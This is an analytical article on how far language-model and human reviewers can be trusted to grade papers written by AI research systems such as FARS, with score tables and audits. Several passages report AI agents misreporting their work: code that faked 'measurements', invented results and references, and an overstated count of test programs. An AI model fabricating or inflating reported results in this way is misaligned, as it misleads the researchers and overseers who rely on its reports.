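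FARS's lead is too consistent to be luck when Gemini or Claude is the grader. It is less certain with GPT-5.4, especially against CycleResearcher, which FARS beat on three proposals and tied on the other twelve. If both systems were equally likely to win each proposal that didn't end in a tie, one of them would win all three with a probability of 2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25. GPT-5.4's grades are therefore compatible with FARS being somewhat better than CycleResearcher, but also with no difference between them.

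## How far can language models be trusted to grade research papers?

Ravideshik and Kejriwal treat the agreement between Gemini and Claude as evidence that automated grading is reliable, but two reviewers can agree and both be wrong. Studies that compare LLM reviewers with people, or with the code behind a paper, find that LLM grades partly reflect quality. They also find that the grades are often too high for machine-written papers and that standards vary widely between models.

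### Why agreement is not accuracy

The three models in the preprint come from different companies, but they were probably trained on much of the same text, including many of the same research papers. They could easily all give higher scores to papers with confident prose or a detailed methods section, and miss the same faults.

More reviewers help only if their errors differ. If n reviewers are equally accurate and the errors of any two have a correlation of r, their average is as precise as that of

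n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

reviewers whose errors are unrelated. Three reviewers with r = 0 count as three. With r = 0.6 they count as 3 ÷ 2.2 ≈ 1.4, and with r = 1 they count as one.

The preprint's correlation of 0.907 measures agreement between the grades, so it is not r, which measures agreement between the errors. Finding r requires an outside standard, such as expert opinions or a confirmed fault in the code.

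### FARS's scores from SAR and from people

Tang and co-authors had both kinds of score for FARS's papers. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer (SAR) rated 165 of the 166 papers from the public run, and human experts reviewed 140. Both used a scale from 0 to 10 modelled on that of the conference ICLR, with 6 as the threshold for acceptance:

| | SAR | Human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 165 | 140 |
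| Average score | 5.00 | 3.23 |
| Papers scoring 6 or more | 1.8% | 11.4% |

SAR's average was 1.77 points higher than the experts'. Part of this gap may exist because the experts had the code, logs and raw data, while SAR had only the paper. But the experts' instructions were more lenient than a conference's. They were told not to mark a paper down for being short and to give full credit for a well-tested negative result. Under ordinary conference standards, they might have scored the papers even lower.

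In the last row, by contrast, people gave more papers a passing score than SAR did. This is mostly because many papers had only one human reviewer, so a single 6 was enough. Of the 16 papers that people passed, 14 had one review. Of the 95 papers with at least two reviews, only two (2.1 percent) passed, which is close to SAR's figure.

SAR's scores also vary little. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, their standard deviation across 102 FARS papers was only 0.62. A score of 5 was typical for papers that experts usually considered well below the bar, even though it looks like a near miss.

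Tang and co-authors acknowledge that SAR is more lenient than people, and they use its scores only to compare systems with each other. But some evidence suggests that SAR isn't equally lenient towards every system, which would make those comparisons less reliable. SAR scored FARS higher than people did, but it scored The AI Scientist v1 and CycleResearcher lower. The specialists in Weng and colleagues' study gave those two systems averages of 3.6 and 4.8, while SAR gave the papers that Tang and co-authors collected from them 2.29 and 2.78.

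The two studies used different reviewers and instructions, and Weng and colleagues had picked CycleResearcher's papers from many candidates, so the size of these differences means little. But the differences are a good reason not to estimate human ratings by subtracting 1.77 points from every system's SAR score.

### Where did the 4.21 come from?

Early publicity for FARS compared its average SAR score, then 5.05, with an average of 4.21 for submissions to ICLR 2026. This made FARS look better than the typical researcher who submits to a leading conference.

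The 4.21 very probably came from the conference's human reviewers, not from SAR. SAR gave ICLR 2025 submissions an average of 5.42, after weighting for the conference's acceptance rate, and even rejected papers averaged 5.34. For SAR to average 4.21 a year later, the typical 2026 submission would have to be far worse than the typical rejected paper from 2025. A fall in human scores is easier to explain, because ICLR 2026 reviewers could choose only even numbers. A paper just below the bar received a 4, where earlier reviewers could give it a 5.

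If the 4.21 is a human average, the publicity compared a lenient reviewer's opinion of FARS with strict reviewers' opinion of everyone else. Keeping the type of reviewer the same reverses the result:

| Reviewer | FARS papers | Conference submissions |
|---|---|---|
| SAR | 5.06 | 5.42 (ICLR 2025) |
| People | 3.23 | 4.21 (ICLR 2026) |

FARS trails by about 0.4 points when SAR does the grading and by about a point when people do. The comparison based on human grades is rough, because the people who reviewed FARS's papers were volunteers who had their own instructions and could check the code.

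### How well does SAR predict a conference's decisions?

*How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, a paper by Cornell University researchers, reports that SAR's scores separated accepted from rejected ICLR 2025 papers far less clearly than human reviewers' scores did. The comparison is a little unfair to SAR because the conference had used those human scores to make its decisions, so accepted papers were almost guaranteed to have much higher human scores than rejected ones.

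SAR's written advice gives a fairer test. SAR doesn't issue a formal decision, so the researchers read every review and labelled it an acceptance or a rejection, counting phrases such as "borderline accept" as acceptances. By this measure, SAR favored accepting 76 percent of the papers ICLR had accepted, but also 52 percent of those ICLR had rejected.

ICLR accepts about 32 percent of submissions. At that rate, SAR would recommend 0.32 × 76% + 0.68 × 52% ≈ 60 percent of them, and the conference would have accepted about 41 percent of the papers SAR recommended. A recommendation from SAR therefore gives only a little useful information about whether a paper was accepted.

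SAR's comments and scores are also inconsistent for machine-written papers. Papers by the coding agent Claude Code scored 5.45 on average, slightly above the rejected human papers, yet SAR favored accepting only 41 percent of them. It favored accepting 22 percent of FARS's papers. The comments seem to identify weaknesses that the scores mostly don't reflect, so anyone who collects only the scores misses some of what SAR found.

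### What changed when reviewers could see the code

Claude Code's papers came from ResearchArena, a test by the same researchers in which three coding agents produced 117 papers across 13 areas of computer science. After SAR graded the text, the three agents reviewed all the papers, with read-only access to the code, logs and results. The researchers told them to compare every number in the tables with the saved results, look up the references, and reject any paper whose numbers didn't match. Finally, the researchers checked each paper by hand.

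| Agent that wrote the papers | SAR's average | Average from reviewers with code | Papers that didn't match their code or results | Papers with false references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 5.45 | 4.60 | 31% | 36% |
| Codex | 4.93 | 4.51 | 5% | 8% |
| Kimi Code | 4.24 | 3.38 | 77% | 72% |

Every agent's average fell when the reviewers had access to the files, and Claude Code's lead over Codex almost disappeared. Some papers' scores fell much further. SAR gave 5.30 to a paper by Kimi Code on privacy in compressed models, but all three reviewers with access gave it a 0, the grade for fabricated or trivial work. In another Kimi Code paper, on adapting image models, the researchers found that the code already contained the desired results and varied them slightly to generate "measurements". SAR gave that paper 4.40, about average for Kimi Code, and the reviewers with access gave it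 2.67.

SAR also scored Codex's papers higher in areas that need GPUs, such as computer vision, than in areas that don't (5.16 versus 4.55). The reviewers with access scored the two groups almost equally. The researchers suggest that agents can produce better-looking papers in the popular fields that need GPUs, even though the experiments there are harder to run correctly.

Access to the code may not account for the whole drop, because the reviewers with access also used different models and instructions from SAR's. Luo and colleagues' test, described earlier, isolates the effect better because they changed only which materials the model could access. The model's accuracy at detecting bad research practice rose from 51 to 74 percent.

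That still leaves many errors. Claude Code claimed in one paper to have tested its ideas about compilers on 87 programs, but the paper's files supported only 20. A person treated the mismatch as serious, but the reviewers with access to the files did not. They gave the paper an average of 5.33, one of the higher grades in the experiment, although they had been told to reject papers with this kind of mismatch.

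The researchers concluded that none of the 117 papers was good enough for a leading conference. If they had relied on SAR alone, they could have reported that Claude Code's papers matched the average human submission.

Ravideshik and Kejriwal do not report checking any of their 75 papers against its code. Their reviewers could notice a poorly explained method, but could not have known whether anyone had run it.

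### Different standards and self-preference

ResearchArena also shows how much a grade depends on which model gives it. All three agents reviewed the same papers with the same files and guidelines:

| Reviewer | Claude Code's papers | Codex's papers | Kimi Code's papers | All papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | 2.9 | 3.9 | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| Claude Code | 4.6 | 4.0 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| Kimi Code | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.0 | 5.7 |

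The strictest and most lenient reviewers were 2.8 points apart on average, which is more than the difference between SAR's scores and the human experts' scores for FARS's papers. Replacing one reviewer could therefore change a system's score more than improving the system would.

Two of these reviewers, Codex (running GPT-5.4) and Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.6), used the same language models as the preprint. GPT-5.4 was stricter than Claude by about a point here, but more lenient in the preprint, where it gave most rival papers a 2 and Claude gave them a 1. A model's strictness seems to change with the instructions and the papers, so a researcher can't measure it once and correct for it.

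Of the three agents, only Codex showed possible signs of favoring its own papers. It scored them a full point above Claude Code's, while the other two reviewers scored Claude Code's higher by 0.5 or 0.6. But Codex's papers also had by far the fewest mismatches with their code, so Codex may have given accuracy more weight as a reviewer. Claude Code preferred its own papers to Codex's by about the same margin as Kimi Code preferred Claude Code's, which suggests Claude Code had little or no bias. Kimi Code ranked its own papers last. In this experiment, a reviewer's general strictness affected its scores more than whose paper it was reading.

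Self-preference could still have affected the preprint's results, but the published details aren't enough to tell. The four rivals used GPT-4o, and GPT-5.4, from the same company, gave them the most generous grades. This may reflect a preference for related models, but it could equally come from a reviewer that gives almost everything a 2. Analemma hasn't disclosed which language models FARS uses, so nobody outside the company can check whether Gemini or Claude was grading text from its own model family.

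A system can also score better with LLM reviewers because its developers used one to improve it. The clearest case is CycleResearcher, whose papers scored much higher with the model used to train it than with people. FARS gets a milder form of this feedback from language models that assess its proposals and check its drafts for unsupported claims. These checks probably improve its papers, but they may also move them towards whatever language models rate highly, and another language model would have trouble distinguishing the two effects.

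### Can models judge research proposals?

A reviewer also has to judge whether research was worth doing. *TASTE* (The AI Safety Taste Evaluation; Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests this judgment in models by showing them two proposals for AI safety research and asking which one experienced researchers preferred.

People disagree so often about such questions that most of the effort went into finding pairs of proposals with a fairly clear answer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals, and four researchers independently scored those in each set from 1 to 5. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and could revise their scores. Some disagreements were about whether a technique would work, but others arose only because someone had misread the text.

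Researchers agreed with each other an estimated 53 percent of the time before the discussions, and an estimated 68 percent of the time on preferences they still held strongly afterwards. Baig and colleagues then kept only pairs whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs with an estimated agreement of 77 percent.

The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, matched the researchers' preference on 60 percent of the pairs, compared with the 50 percent expected from guessing. With only 92 pairs, each model's result has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, and almost all the other models' results were too close to 50 percent to distinguish from guessing. Two of those models, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, were among the leaders on other tasks, so being generally capable doesn't seem to make a model good at judging research.

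Fable 5 did better, at 69 percent, on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different questions. If those pairs were part of the 92, it got only about 4 of the other 18 right. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that this is because models give too much weight to how directly each proposal answers the question when both answer the same one. Reviewers who compare several systems' papers on one proposal, as in the preprint, might make a similar mistake and favor the paper that follows the plan most closely. Eighteen pairs are too few to be confident about this, though.

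A commenter on the forum LessWrong, where *TASTE* also appeared, objected that neither the researchers nor Fable 5 had a fair chance to judge the proposals well. By the commenter's estimate, the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and Fable 5 used little computation and couldn't search the web. Both might do better with more time. The test also measures agreement with researchers' opinions, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which ones led to good research.

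TASTE is harder than the preprint's task in one way, because well-written plans are often about equally good, while a paper that never explains its method has an obvious fault. Models could therefore do badly on TASTE and still recognize a very poor paper. But the result casts doubt on their grades for originality and significance, which depend on the same kind of judgment.

### Human reviewers are unreliable too

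LLM reviewers shouldn't be held to a standard that people don't meet. In the 2021 NeurIPS experiment described earlier, two committees judged the same papers. Tang and co-authors cite an analysis in which the committees disagreed about accepting 23 percent of the papers, and their average scores correlated at only about 0.58. They also cite ICLR research in which two reviewers of the same paper typically differed by about 1.5 points out of ten.

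The second NeurIPS committee can be compared with SAR by asking how often each repeated an earlier decision:

| | Accepted papers it also accepted | Rejected papers it also rejected | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second NeurIPS committee | 48% | 83% | 66% |
| SAR on ICLR 2025 papers | 76% | 48% | 62% |

On the combined measure, SAR is almost as good as a second committee of experts. The four-point difference is well within the margin of error for 200 papers, and the two tests used different conferences and years. In their *Nature* paper on The AI Scientist, Lu and colleagues similarly found that their own automated reviewer matched conference decisions about as well as one human committee matched another.

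This is the best argument for LLM reviewers, and it makes the warnings about SAR seem a little harsh, because no reviewer can predict a conference's decision very well if that decision is partly luck.

But SAR and the committee made different kinds of errors. The committee rejected many papers that the first committee had accepted, while SAR accepted about half of the rejected ones. A conference might tolerate either kind of error, but a reviewer that approves half of the weak papers is much less useful for a system that can write a paper every few hours, most of them weak.

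Both tests also used papers written by people. A conference submission rarely contains results that nobody measured, so a reviewer who trusts the numbers will usually be right. Trusting the numbers in a machine-written paper can be a serious mistake, and a language model's record on human papers doesn't show how often it will make that mistake.

Noise in human grades is also easier to reduce. If one expert is harsh and another generous, the average grade from several experts is closer to fair. Averaging five reviews from the same model reduces random variation, but any bias toward polished text will affect all five.

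### What LLM reviewers are good for

LLM reviewers are much faster than human reviewers. It took 55 volunteers about three weeks to review 140 of FARS's papers, whereas the preprint's three models needed at most half an hour per paper. SAR's average score for FARS was also stable, at 5.00, 5.05 and 5.06 in three reports covering different numbers of papers. A developer could use such a reviewer to find unclear passages in a draft, or to check whether a new version of a system writes noticeably better papers than the last one. The developer should occasionally have people confirm the result, because a system can improve its scores without improving its research.

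LLM reviewers are also reasonable for a first sort of a large collection if losing some good papers is acceptable. In the ICLR test, discarding every paper that SAR advised against would have removed 48 percent of the rejected papers and 24 percent of the accepted ones. A model with access to code and logs can point out mismatches for a person to investigate. ResearchArena suggests that it will find many, but a person should still check any paper that passes before anyone relies on it.

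The evidence doesn't support using a model's score to estimate whether a conference would accept a paper. It also doesn't support ranking papers or systems with similar scores, since a different reviewer could easily reverse the order. A large and consistent difference, like the one Gemini and Claude found between FARS and its rivals, is more informative. It probably reflects a real difference in the text, but the reviewers didn't have the facts needed to tell whether the research is also better.

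Researchers can grade papers quickly with a model, then use expert grades for a random sample to correct the model's average. Suppose a model gives 150 papers by one system an average score of 5.0. Experts then grade a random 20 of those papers and score them an average of 1.5 points lower than the model did. The corrected estimate of the average for all 150 is 5.0 − 1.5 = 3.5. If the gap between the model's and experts' scores has a standard deviation of 1.5 points across papers, the standard error of that estimate is about 1.5 ÷ √20 ≈ 0.34.

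This works better than using the 20 expert grades alone if the model's scores tend to rise and fall with the experts'. But each system needs its own sample, because a model may overrate one system's papers and underrate another's. Twenty grades for each of the five systems in the preprint would come to 100, but the benchmark currently has only 75 papers, so experts would have to grade all of them.

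## What did human reviewers find in FARS's papers?

Analemma asked volunteer researchers to review FARS's papers with access to the code and logs, and the average rating was 3.17 out of 10. The reviewers often found the papers well motivated but nearly always found fault with the experiments. They reported integrity violations in more than a quarter of the papers. The study didn't include papers by other systems, so it shows roughly how good FARS's papers are but not whether they are twice as good as a rival's.

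### How the review worked

Analemma posted an open call for reviewers on social media, and 583 people applied. Tang and co-authors selected 88 of them, mainly for their academic standing, their reviewing experience and how well their research areas matched FARS's topics. Most were doctoral students. All 88 had reviewed papers before, and 72 had reviewed more than 20.

The reviewers chose which papers to review from FARS's public run, and each paper could have at most three reviewers. Between March 21 and April 12, 2026, 55 of the 88 reviewers wrote at least one review. 45 papers had one review, 48 had two, 47 had three and 26 had none.

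Reviewers used a form based on the ICLR 2026 review form. They gave each paper an overall rating of 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10, where 0 means "strong reject" and 6 is the threshold for acceptance. They also scored soundness, presentation and contribution from 1 to 4. Reviewers were told to be lenient about short papers and negative results.

In another respect, the instructions were stricter than a conference's. Peer reviewers normally assume that researchers ran the experiments they describe. Analemma told its reviewers not to assume this, and to check each paper's claims against its code, logs and raw output.

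Tang and co-authors found that three of the 284 submitted reviews were attached to the wrong paper. They moved one to the correct FARS paper and removed the other two, one a duplicate of another review and one about a paper that FARS hadn't written. This left 282 reviews.

### The ratings

| Overall rating | Reviews | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 23 | 8.2% |
| 2 | 121 | 42.9% |
| 4 | 88 | 31.2% |
| 6 | 50 | 17.7% |
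| 8 or 10 | 0 | 0% |

The median rating was 2. No reviewer gave more than a 6, so a paper could average 6 only if all its reviewers gave it a 6. This is one reason 14 of the 16 papers that passed (11.4 percent of those reviewed) had only one reviewer.

Papers with only one reviewer did unusually well. Of these 45 papers, 14 (31 percent) received a 6, compared with 36 of the other 237 reviews (15 percent). This may be because reviewers chose which papers to review, and someone who picks a paper nobody else chose may have a special interest in its topic. A few generous reviewers could also account for the difference.

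Only two of the 95 papers with more than one review received a 6 from every reviewer, which is about what chance would produce. If each of those reviews had a 15.2 percent probability of being a 6, regardless of the paper, the expected number among the 48 papers with two reviews and the 47 with three would be 48 × 0.152² + 47 × 0.152³ ≈ 1.3. The ratings therefore provide little evidence that the reviewers agreed on which papers deserved to pass.

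The reviewers agreed somewhat better overall. They gave identical ratings to 28.4 percent of the 95 papers, and their highest and lowest ratings were one step apart for another 47.4 percent. For 4.2 percent, one reviewer gave a 0 and another gave a 6. The average gap between the highest and lowest ratings was 2.0 points, compared with about 2.3 if the ratings were shuffled randomly among the papers. Tang and co-authors point out that conference reviewers also disagree a lot. The average over all 282 reviews is still fairly dependable, but a single paper's rating is much less so.

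On the 1–4 scales, the reviewers gave an average of 2.46 for presentation, 2.15 for soundness and 2.00 for contribution. No review gave contribution a 4. Contribution also correlated most strongly with the overall rating, at 0.74, compared with 0.65 for soundness and 0.45 for presentation. Better writing alone would probably not have raised the ratings much.

The reviewers were more confident about bad papers than good ones. On a scale from 1 to 5, their average confidence was 4.30 when they gave a 0 and 3.46 when they gave a 6.

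### What the reviewers praised and criticized

Tang and co-authors had Claude Opus 4.6 sort the comments in each review into categories. They don't report checking its labels by hand, so small differences between the percentages may not mean much. This table compares the 144 reviews with a rating of 0 or 2 with the 50 that gave a 6:

| Subject | Praised, rating 0–2 | Praised, rating 6 | Criticized, rating 0–2 | Criticized, rating 6 |
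|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 52.8% | 78.0% | 88.2% | 100% |
| Methodology | 59.7% | 74.0% | 61.8% | 62.0% |
| Results | 38.9% | 64.0% | 60.4% | 48.0% |
| Novelty and contribution | 21.5% | 54.0% | 42.4% | 18.0% |
| Motivation | 52.1% | 64.0% | 11.1% | 2.0% |
| Writing | 40.3% | 36.0% | 24.3% | 12.0% |

Reviewers criticized the experiments in 92.9 percent of reviews. The most common complaints were that FARS tested too few datasets or domains and that the findings might not hold in other settings, each in 46.8 percent of reviews. In 31.9 percent, reviewers wanted tests that remove parts of a method to see which ones matter, and in 30.1 percent they found the baselines weak.

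Some of this follows from FARS's short format. But Tang and co-authors concede that several papers lacked even the few well-chosen experiments that a short paper needs to support its central claim.

Every review that gave a 6 also criticized the experiments, so that complaint doesn't distinguish FARS's better papers from its worse ones. Praise for novelty distinguishes them more clearly. It appeared in 54.0 percent of the reviews that gave a 6, but in only 21.5 percent of those that gave a 0 or 2.

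*AI Scientist Mission Control (AIMC)*, which used the Stanford Agentic Reviewer's (SAR's) automated reviews of 103 FARS papers, concluded instead that rigor, more than novelty, separated the stronger papers from the weaker ones. Papers that scored below 5 drew more criticism for weak baselines, missing related work and too little statistical testing. The two studies divided the papers differently and used different categories, so they don't directly contradict each other. But human reviewers may give more weight than SAR to whether a finding is new.

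In 18.1 percent of reviews, the reviewer also praised FARS for a detailed analysis of errors or failed cases, which many researchers leave out.

In *Science or Slop?*, Lee and colleagues (2026) found another weakness by comparing AI-generated papers with human-written ones. They paired 143 FARS papers with papers on similar topics accepted by leading conferences, and added 247 pairs from Agents4Science, a 2025 conference for research by AI systems. One of their six measures was whether a paper with a table of results also showed at least one concrete example, such as a model's answer to a particular question. Without examples, readers can't see what a success or failure looked like.

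On this measure, the human-written paper did better in 76.4 percent of pairs, counting each tie as half a win. Since a paper either has an example or doesn't, the share of papers without one must have been about 53 percentage points higher among the AI papers (2 × 76.4 − 100). Oh and colleagues don't give this result for FARS alone. A long conference paper with an appendix has more room for examples, but the gap is large, and one example would take up little space even in a short paper.

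### Three of the better papers

Tang and co-authors present three papers as representative examples, and each received two 6s and a 4. They are the same three that Analemma posted to a preprint server, so they are well above average.

Reviewers praised the Tang and colleagues paper on Attention Sorting (FA0328), the negative result described earlier, for clearly refuting its own hypothesis. Its average soundness score was 2.00, slightly below the average for all reviews, but its average contribution score was 2.67, well above average. Its high rating therefore seems to come more from the value of the finding than from the quality of the test.

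Reviewers praised the Tang and colleagues paper on compression (FA0029) as a clean test of a single change. That praise was too generous, because the experiment changed two things at once, as noted earlier. The reviewers missed this even though they had access to the code. The small gain in accuracy was also an average over only two runs with different calibration data.

The third paper, FA0064, is *NLL-Guided Full-Attention Layer Selection for Training-Free Sliding-Window Adaptation* (Tang, Hu and colleagues, 2026). It is about making language models faster on long texts. A model processes text through a stack of layers. A layer with full attention can use the whole text, which is slow, while a layer with sliding-window attention uses mostly the last few thousand tokens. FARS had to choose which nine of a model's 36 layers would keep full attention while the model read the prompt.

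It started with every layer on the sliding window, then switched one layer at a time to full attention and measured how much better the model predicted the correct answers. The score for layer ℓ was

Δ(ℓ) = L(window at ℓ) − L(full attention at ℓ),

where L is the average negative log-likelihood of the answer's tokens, which falls as the model gives them a higher probability. FARS kept full attention in the nine layers with the highest scores. The model then answered 64.6 percent of 500 questions correctly, compared with 54.2 percent for nine evenly spaced layers and 65.0 percent for 18.

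The result is useful if it holds up, but the evidence is narrow in the way reviewers complained about. FARS tested one model on one benchmark. It ran only one of the five comparison methods itself and copied the other four results, including the 54.2 and 65.0 percent figures, from an earlier paper. Small differences in setup between the two studies could affect the comparison.

One of the paper's checks was also nearly meaningless. To show that its scores measured a layer's need for distant text rather than its general sensitivity, FARS scored the layers again on short prompts and found only a weak correlation with the original ranking (ρ = 0.306). But the short prompts had about 1,500 tokens and the window covered 2,048, so the two kinds of attention were equivalent. The short-prompt scores could therefore contain little except noise, which would correlate weakly with any ranking.

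One reviewer of FA0064 raised integrity concerns about its artifacts, but Tang and co-authors don't say what they were. When Analemma later posted the paper, it stated that its staff had confirmed the results came from code that had actually run.

### The integrity audit

The form had a separate section, called the AI Integrity Audit, for problems that are common in machine-written papers. It covered eight types:

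| Type of problem | Example | Reviews that mention it | Of these, reviews with a formal violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed experimental design | An unequal comparison, or hidden unfavorable runs | 64 | 22 |
| Internal inconsistency | Different numbers for the same quantity | 37 | 19 |
| Poor language or reasoning | Confident claims without evidence | 31 | 4 |
| Invented methods or baselines | The code runs a different model from the one in the paper | 22 | 20 |
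| Invented results | Numbers that contradict the logs or have no source | 21 | 16 |
| Invented references | A cited paper that doesn't exist | 16 | 13 |
| Mathematical or logical errors | A proof with an unjustified step | 7 | 3 |
| False novelty | A known result presented as new | 5 | 1 |

Reviewers recorded a formal violation in 47 reviews (16.7 percent), covering 39 papers. According to Claude's labels, the text of 124 reviews (44.0 percent) described at least one of the eight problems. The instructions reserved formal violations for deception or for claims that the artifacts contradict. A real reference with garbled author names didn't count, and reviewers usually treated a badly designed experiment as an ordinary weakness.

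The last column adds up to more than 47 because one review could mention several problems. It also doesn't show which problem led the reviewer to record a violation. A review that mentioned both an unfair baseline and an invented reference would count in both rows, even if only the reference led to the violation.

Invented results are probably the most serious type of problem, and 21 reviews mentioned them. FARS checks the numbers in its drafts against the saved results to prevent this, but the checks evidently fail sometimes.

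Formal violations were much more common in reviews with low ratings. Reviewers recorded a violation in 43.5 percent of the reviews that gave a 0 and in 2.0 percent (a single review) of those that gave a 6. Tang and co-authors conclude that violations are concentrated in FARS's weakest papers. But a reviewer who discovers an invented result will give the paper a low rating, so the same pattern would appear even if violations were equally common in papers that otherwise looked good. Comparing the violations one reviewer recorded with the ratings from the same paper's other reviewers would be a better test.

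The audit may also have missed violations. Reviewers recorded 47 violations in 39 papers, so at least 31 of those papers had a violation recorded by only one reviewer. Some of these papers had no other reviewer. For the rest, the other reviewers had the same files but either overlooked the problem or judged it less serious. Since a third of all the reviewed papers had only one reviewer, the true share of papers with a violation could well be higher than the 27.9 percent that reviewers found.

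### Cap-and-Spill

"Cap-and-Spill", the GPU programming paper Mao examined, has two problems the audit was meant to catch. Its unfair baseline would count as flawed experimental design, and its code didn't do what the paper described because it lost some tokens.

The summary of the code that Claude wrote for Mao suggests how dropping tokens could make the method look more efficient. The baseline sent 2.75 megabytes in one transfer. FARS's method sent two transfers of 1.05 megabytes, or 2.10, which looks like a saving of almost a quarter. But each transfer had space for only 16 tokens per expert. To fit all 43 in the worst case between them, the two transfers would have needed 1.05 × 43/16 ≈ 2.8 megabytes, slightly more than the baseline.

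The baseline also reserved new GPU memory every time it ran and made two extra copies of the data, while FARS's method did neither. A programmer could fix both problems without using FARS's idea.

Mao looked at this paper because people were promoting it online as a breakthrough, and called it "deceptively well-written". A single paper chosen for its popularity can't show how often FARS makes such mistakes. Analemma's reviews give a better idea, since 22.7 percent of them mention a flaw in experimental design that could bias the result.

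### How far can the study be trusted?

Analemma, which had a clear interest in the outcome, recruited the reviewers, wrote their instructions and analyzed the results. Two of the FARS paper's six Analemma authors, Xiangkun Hu and Xiangyang Liu, are also listed among the 55 reviewers. Six other reviewers list Fudan University as their affiliation. Analemma's founders had worked there, but the connection is weak because the university is large.

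The two employees probably didn't affect the average much. Analemma asked each reviewer to take about 5 to 10 papers. If each employee had written ten reviews and given a 6 every time, removing their 20 reviews would lower the average only from 3.17 to 2.95. The effect of the company's influence on the instructions is harder to measure, but the instructions favored FARS and the ratings were still low. A company is also unlikely to exaggerate the faults of its own product, so the low ratings are more believable than high ones would have been.

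Reviewers chose which papers to review, which could have raised or lowered the average score. Nobody reviewed 26 of the papers, perhaps because they looked dull or because few volunteers knew the topic. If all 26 had received a 0, the average would have been about 2.7 instead of 3.23, and if all had received a 6, about 3.7. Both are well below the acceptance threshold.

The reviewers also disclosed that they had used a language model while preparing 74.5 percent of the reviews, mostly to polish their writing or to summarize. A reviewer who relies on a summary can miss a detail in the paper, and it's hard to know how many reviewers checked the code as thoroughly as the instructions required. The reviews are therefore not purely human, but the language models don't seem to have made them as generous as SAR's.

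A more basic limitation is that FARS wrote every paper in the study, and the reviewers knew it. Some may have been harsh because a machine wrote the papers, and others may have been impressed that it could write them at all. If Analemma had mixed in short papers by people, under the same rules and with no authors named, readers could tell how much of the low average reflects FARS and how much reflects the reviewers' standards.

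### The 15 papers in the preprint

The best check on the preprint's grades for FARS would be to compare them with human ratings of the same 15 papers. Ravideshik and Kejriwal don't make this comparison. Tang and co-authors don't list the ratings of those papers, and their three examples are not among the 15. But Analemma has released the reviews, including all those of the 15 papers. It withheld only six reviews of other papers, at the reviewers' request.

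Anyone with the released reviews could therefore match the two sets of scores. Since reviewers covered 84 percent of the papers, about 13 of the 15 probably have at least one human rating. With so few papers and so much disagreement between reviewers, only a strong relationship would be distinguishable from chance. It would still be useful to know whether people also preferred the web-agent paper (FA0006), which the three language models gave the highest average grade.

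For now, only the overall results can be compared, and they are similar. The human average of 3.17 is 32 percent of the way from 0 to 10, and the preprint's average of 2.27 for FARS is also 32 percent of the way from 1 to 5. The exact match is a coincidence, because the scales and the papers differ. But both groups of reviewers considered FARS's papers weak, and both gave their highest scores for how clearly the papers were written. The human reviews therefore support the preprint's low ratings of FARS's papers, but they provide no evidence about its even lower ratings of the rival systems.

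## Where does FARS stand in other comparisons, and what do stricter tests show?

FARS also came first in Analemma's own comparison, in which one automated reviewer scored papers by seven systems. But its lead over the newer systems was only about a point out of ten, and in September 2026 Google reported a higher score for its own system, ScientistTwo. All these scores come from reading finished papers. Other researchers have rerun systems' code, measured how well their solutions work, or asked experts to grade an AI's attempt at a question the experts had already studied. As far as published results show, FARS has not been tested in any of these stricter ways.

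### Analemma's ranking

The people who reviewed FARS's papers for Analemma didn't review any other system's. To compare systems, Tang and co-authors collected papers that the developers of six other systems had released, and had the Stanford Agentic Reviewer (SAR) score them all from 0 to 10:

| System | Papers | Average SAR score | FARS's average ÷ this average |
|---|---|---|---|
| FARS | 165 | 5.00 | 1.00 |
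| DeepScientist | 3 | 4.13 | 1.21 |
| ScientistOne | 20 | 4.00 | 1.25 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 7 | 3.19 | 1.57 |
| CycleResearcher | 6 | 2.78 | 1.80 |
| The AI Scientist v2 | 3 | 2.40 | 2.08 |
| The AI Scientist v1 | 71 | 2.29 | 2.18 |

The table supports the preprint's finding that FARS's papers look much better than those of CycleResearcher and The AI Scientist. In the table, the rival papers came from their developers' own runs. They were not merged from three studies, and The AI Scientist v1 used Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead of GPT-4o. So the way Ravideshik and Kejriwal ran these systems can't be the only reason the systems scored so far below FARS.

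It is weaker evidence of how the rivals rank. CycleResearcher is ahead of both versions of The AI Scientist, as it was in GPT-5.4's grades, but v1 and v2 are only 0.11 points apart and v2 has just three papers. Data-to-Paper isn't in the table.

The table also shows how much "twice as good" depends on which systems FARS is compared with. The three systems that appear in both the table and the preprint have the table's lowest scores. FARS scored only about 1.2 times as high as DeepScientist and ScientistOne, two newer systems that the preprint left out. These ratios, like the preprint's, depend on where the scale starts, but even if we accept them, they don't show that FARS is twice as good as AI scientist systems in general.

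Tang and co-authors also report that FARS's papers score about 2.3 points higher on average than the other 110 papers. But 71 of those 110 are by v1, the lowest-scoring system. If each of the six systems counts equally, their average rises from 2.74 to 3.13 and FARS's lead falls to about 1.9 points.

The comparison is presented as a reference, not a controlled benchmark. The systems worked on different problems, and each developer chose which papers to release. DeepScientist also has only three papers, too few to estimate its average score reliably. If its papers' scores have a standard deviation of about 0.6, its true average could be anywhere from about 2.6 to 5.6, which includes FARS's 5.00. FARS's lead over ScientistOne is more secure because ScientistOne has 20 papers.

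### ScientistTwo

*ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google system that tries to improve on published research. It starts with the problem and code from a paper accepted at a leading machine learning conference. The system lists weaknesses in the published method, proposes fixes, and tests the most novel ideas on a small part of the data. It then runs the promising ones on the full benchmark and uses the results to develop further ideas.

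Once an idea beats the published method, ScientistTwo removes parts of it to see which ones help, then writes a paper. An automated reviewer called ScholarPeer criticizes the draft, and ScientistTwo runs extra experiments to answer the criticism. If no idea beats the published method, the system stops without writing a paper.

It beat the published result on 86 of 107 problems, by an average of 25.2 percent. The median gain was only 7.7 percent, so a few very large gains must have raised the average. The size of a percentage gain also depends on the measure. Cutting an error rate from 2 to 1 percent is a 50 percent improvement, but the same change raises accuracy from 98 to 99 percent, an improvement of only about 1 percent.

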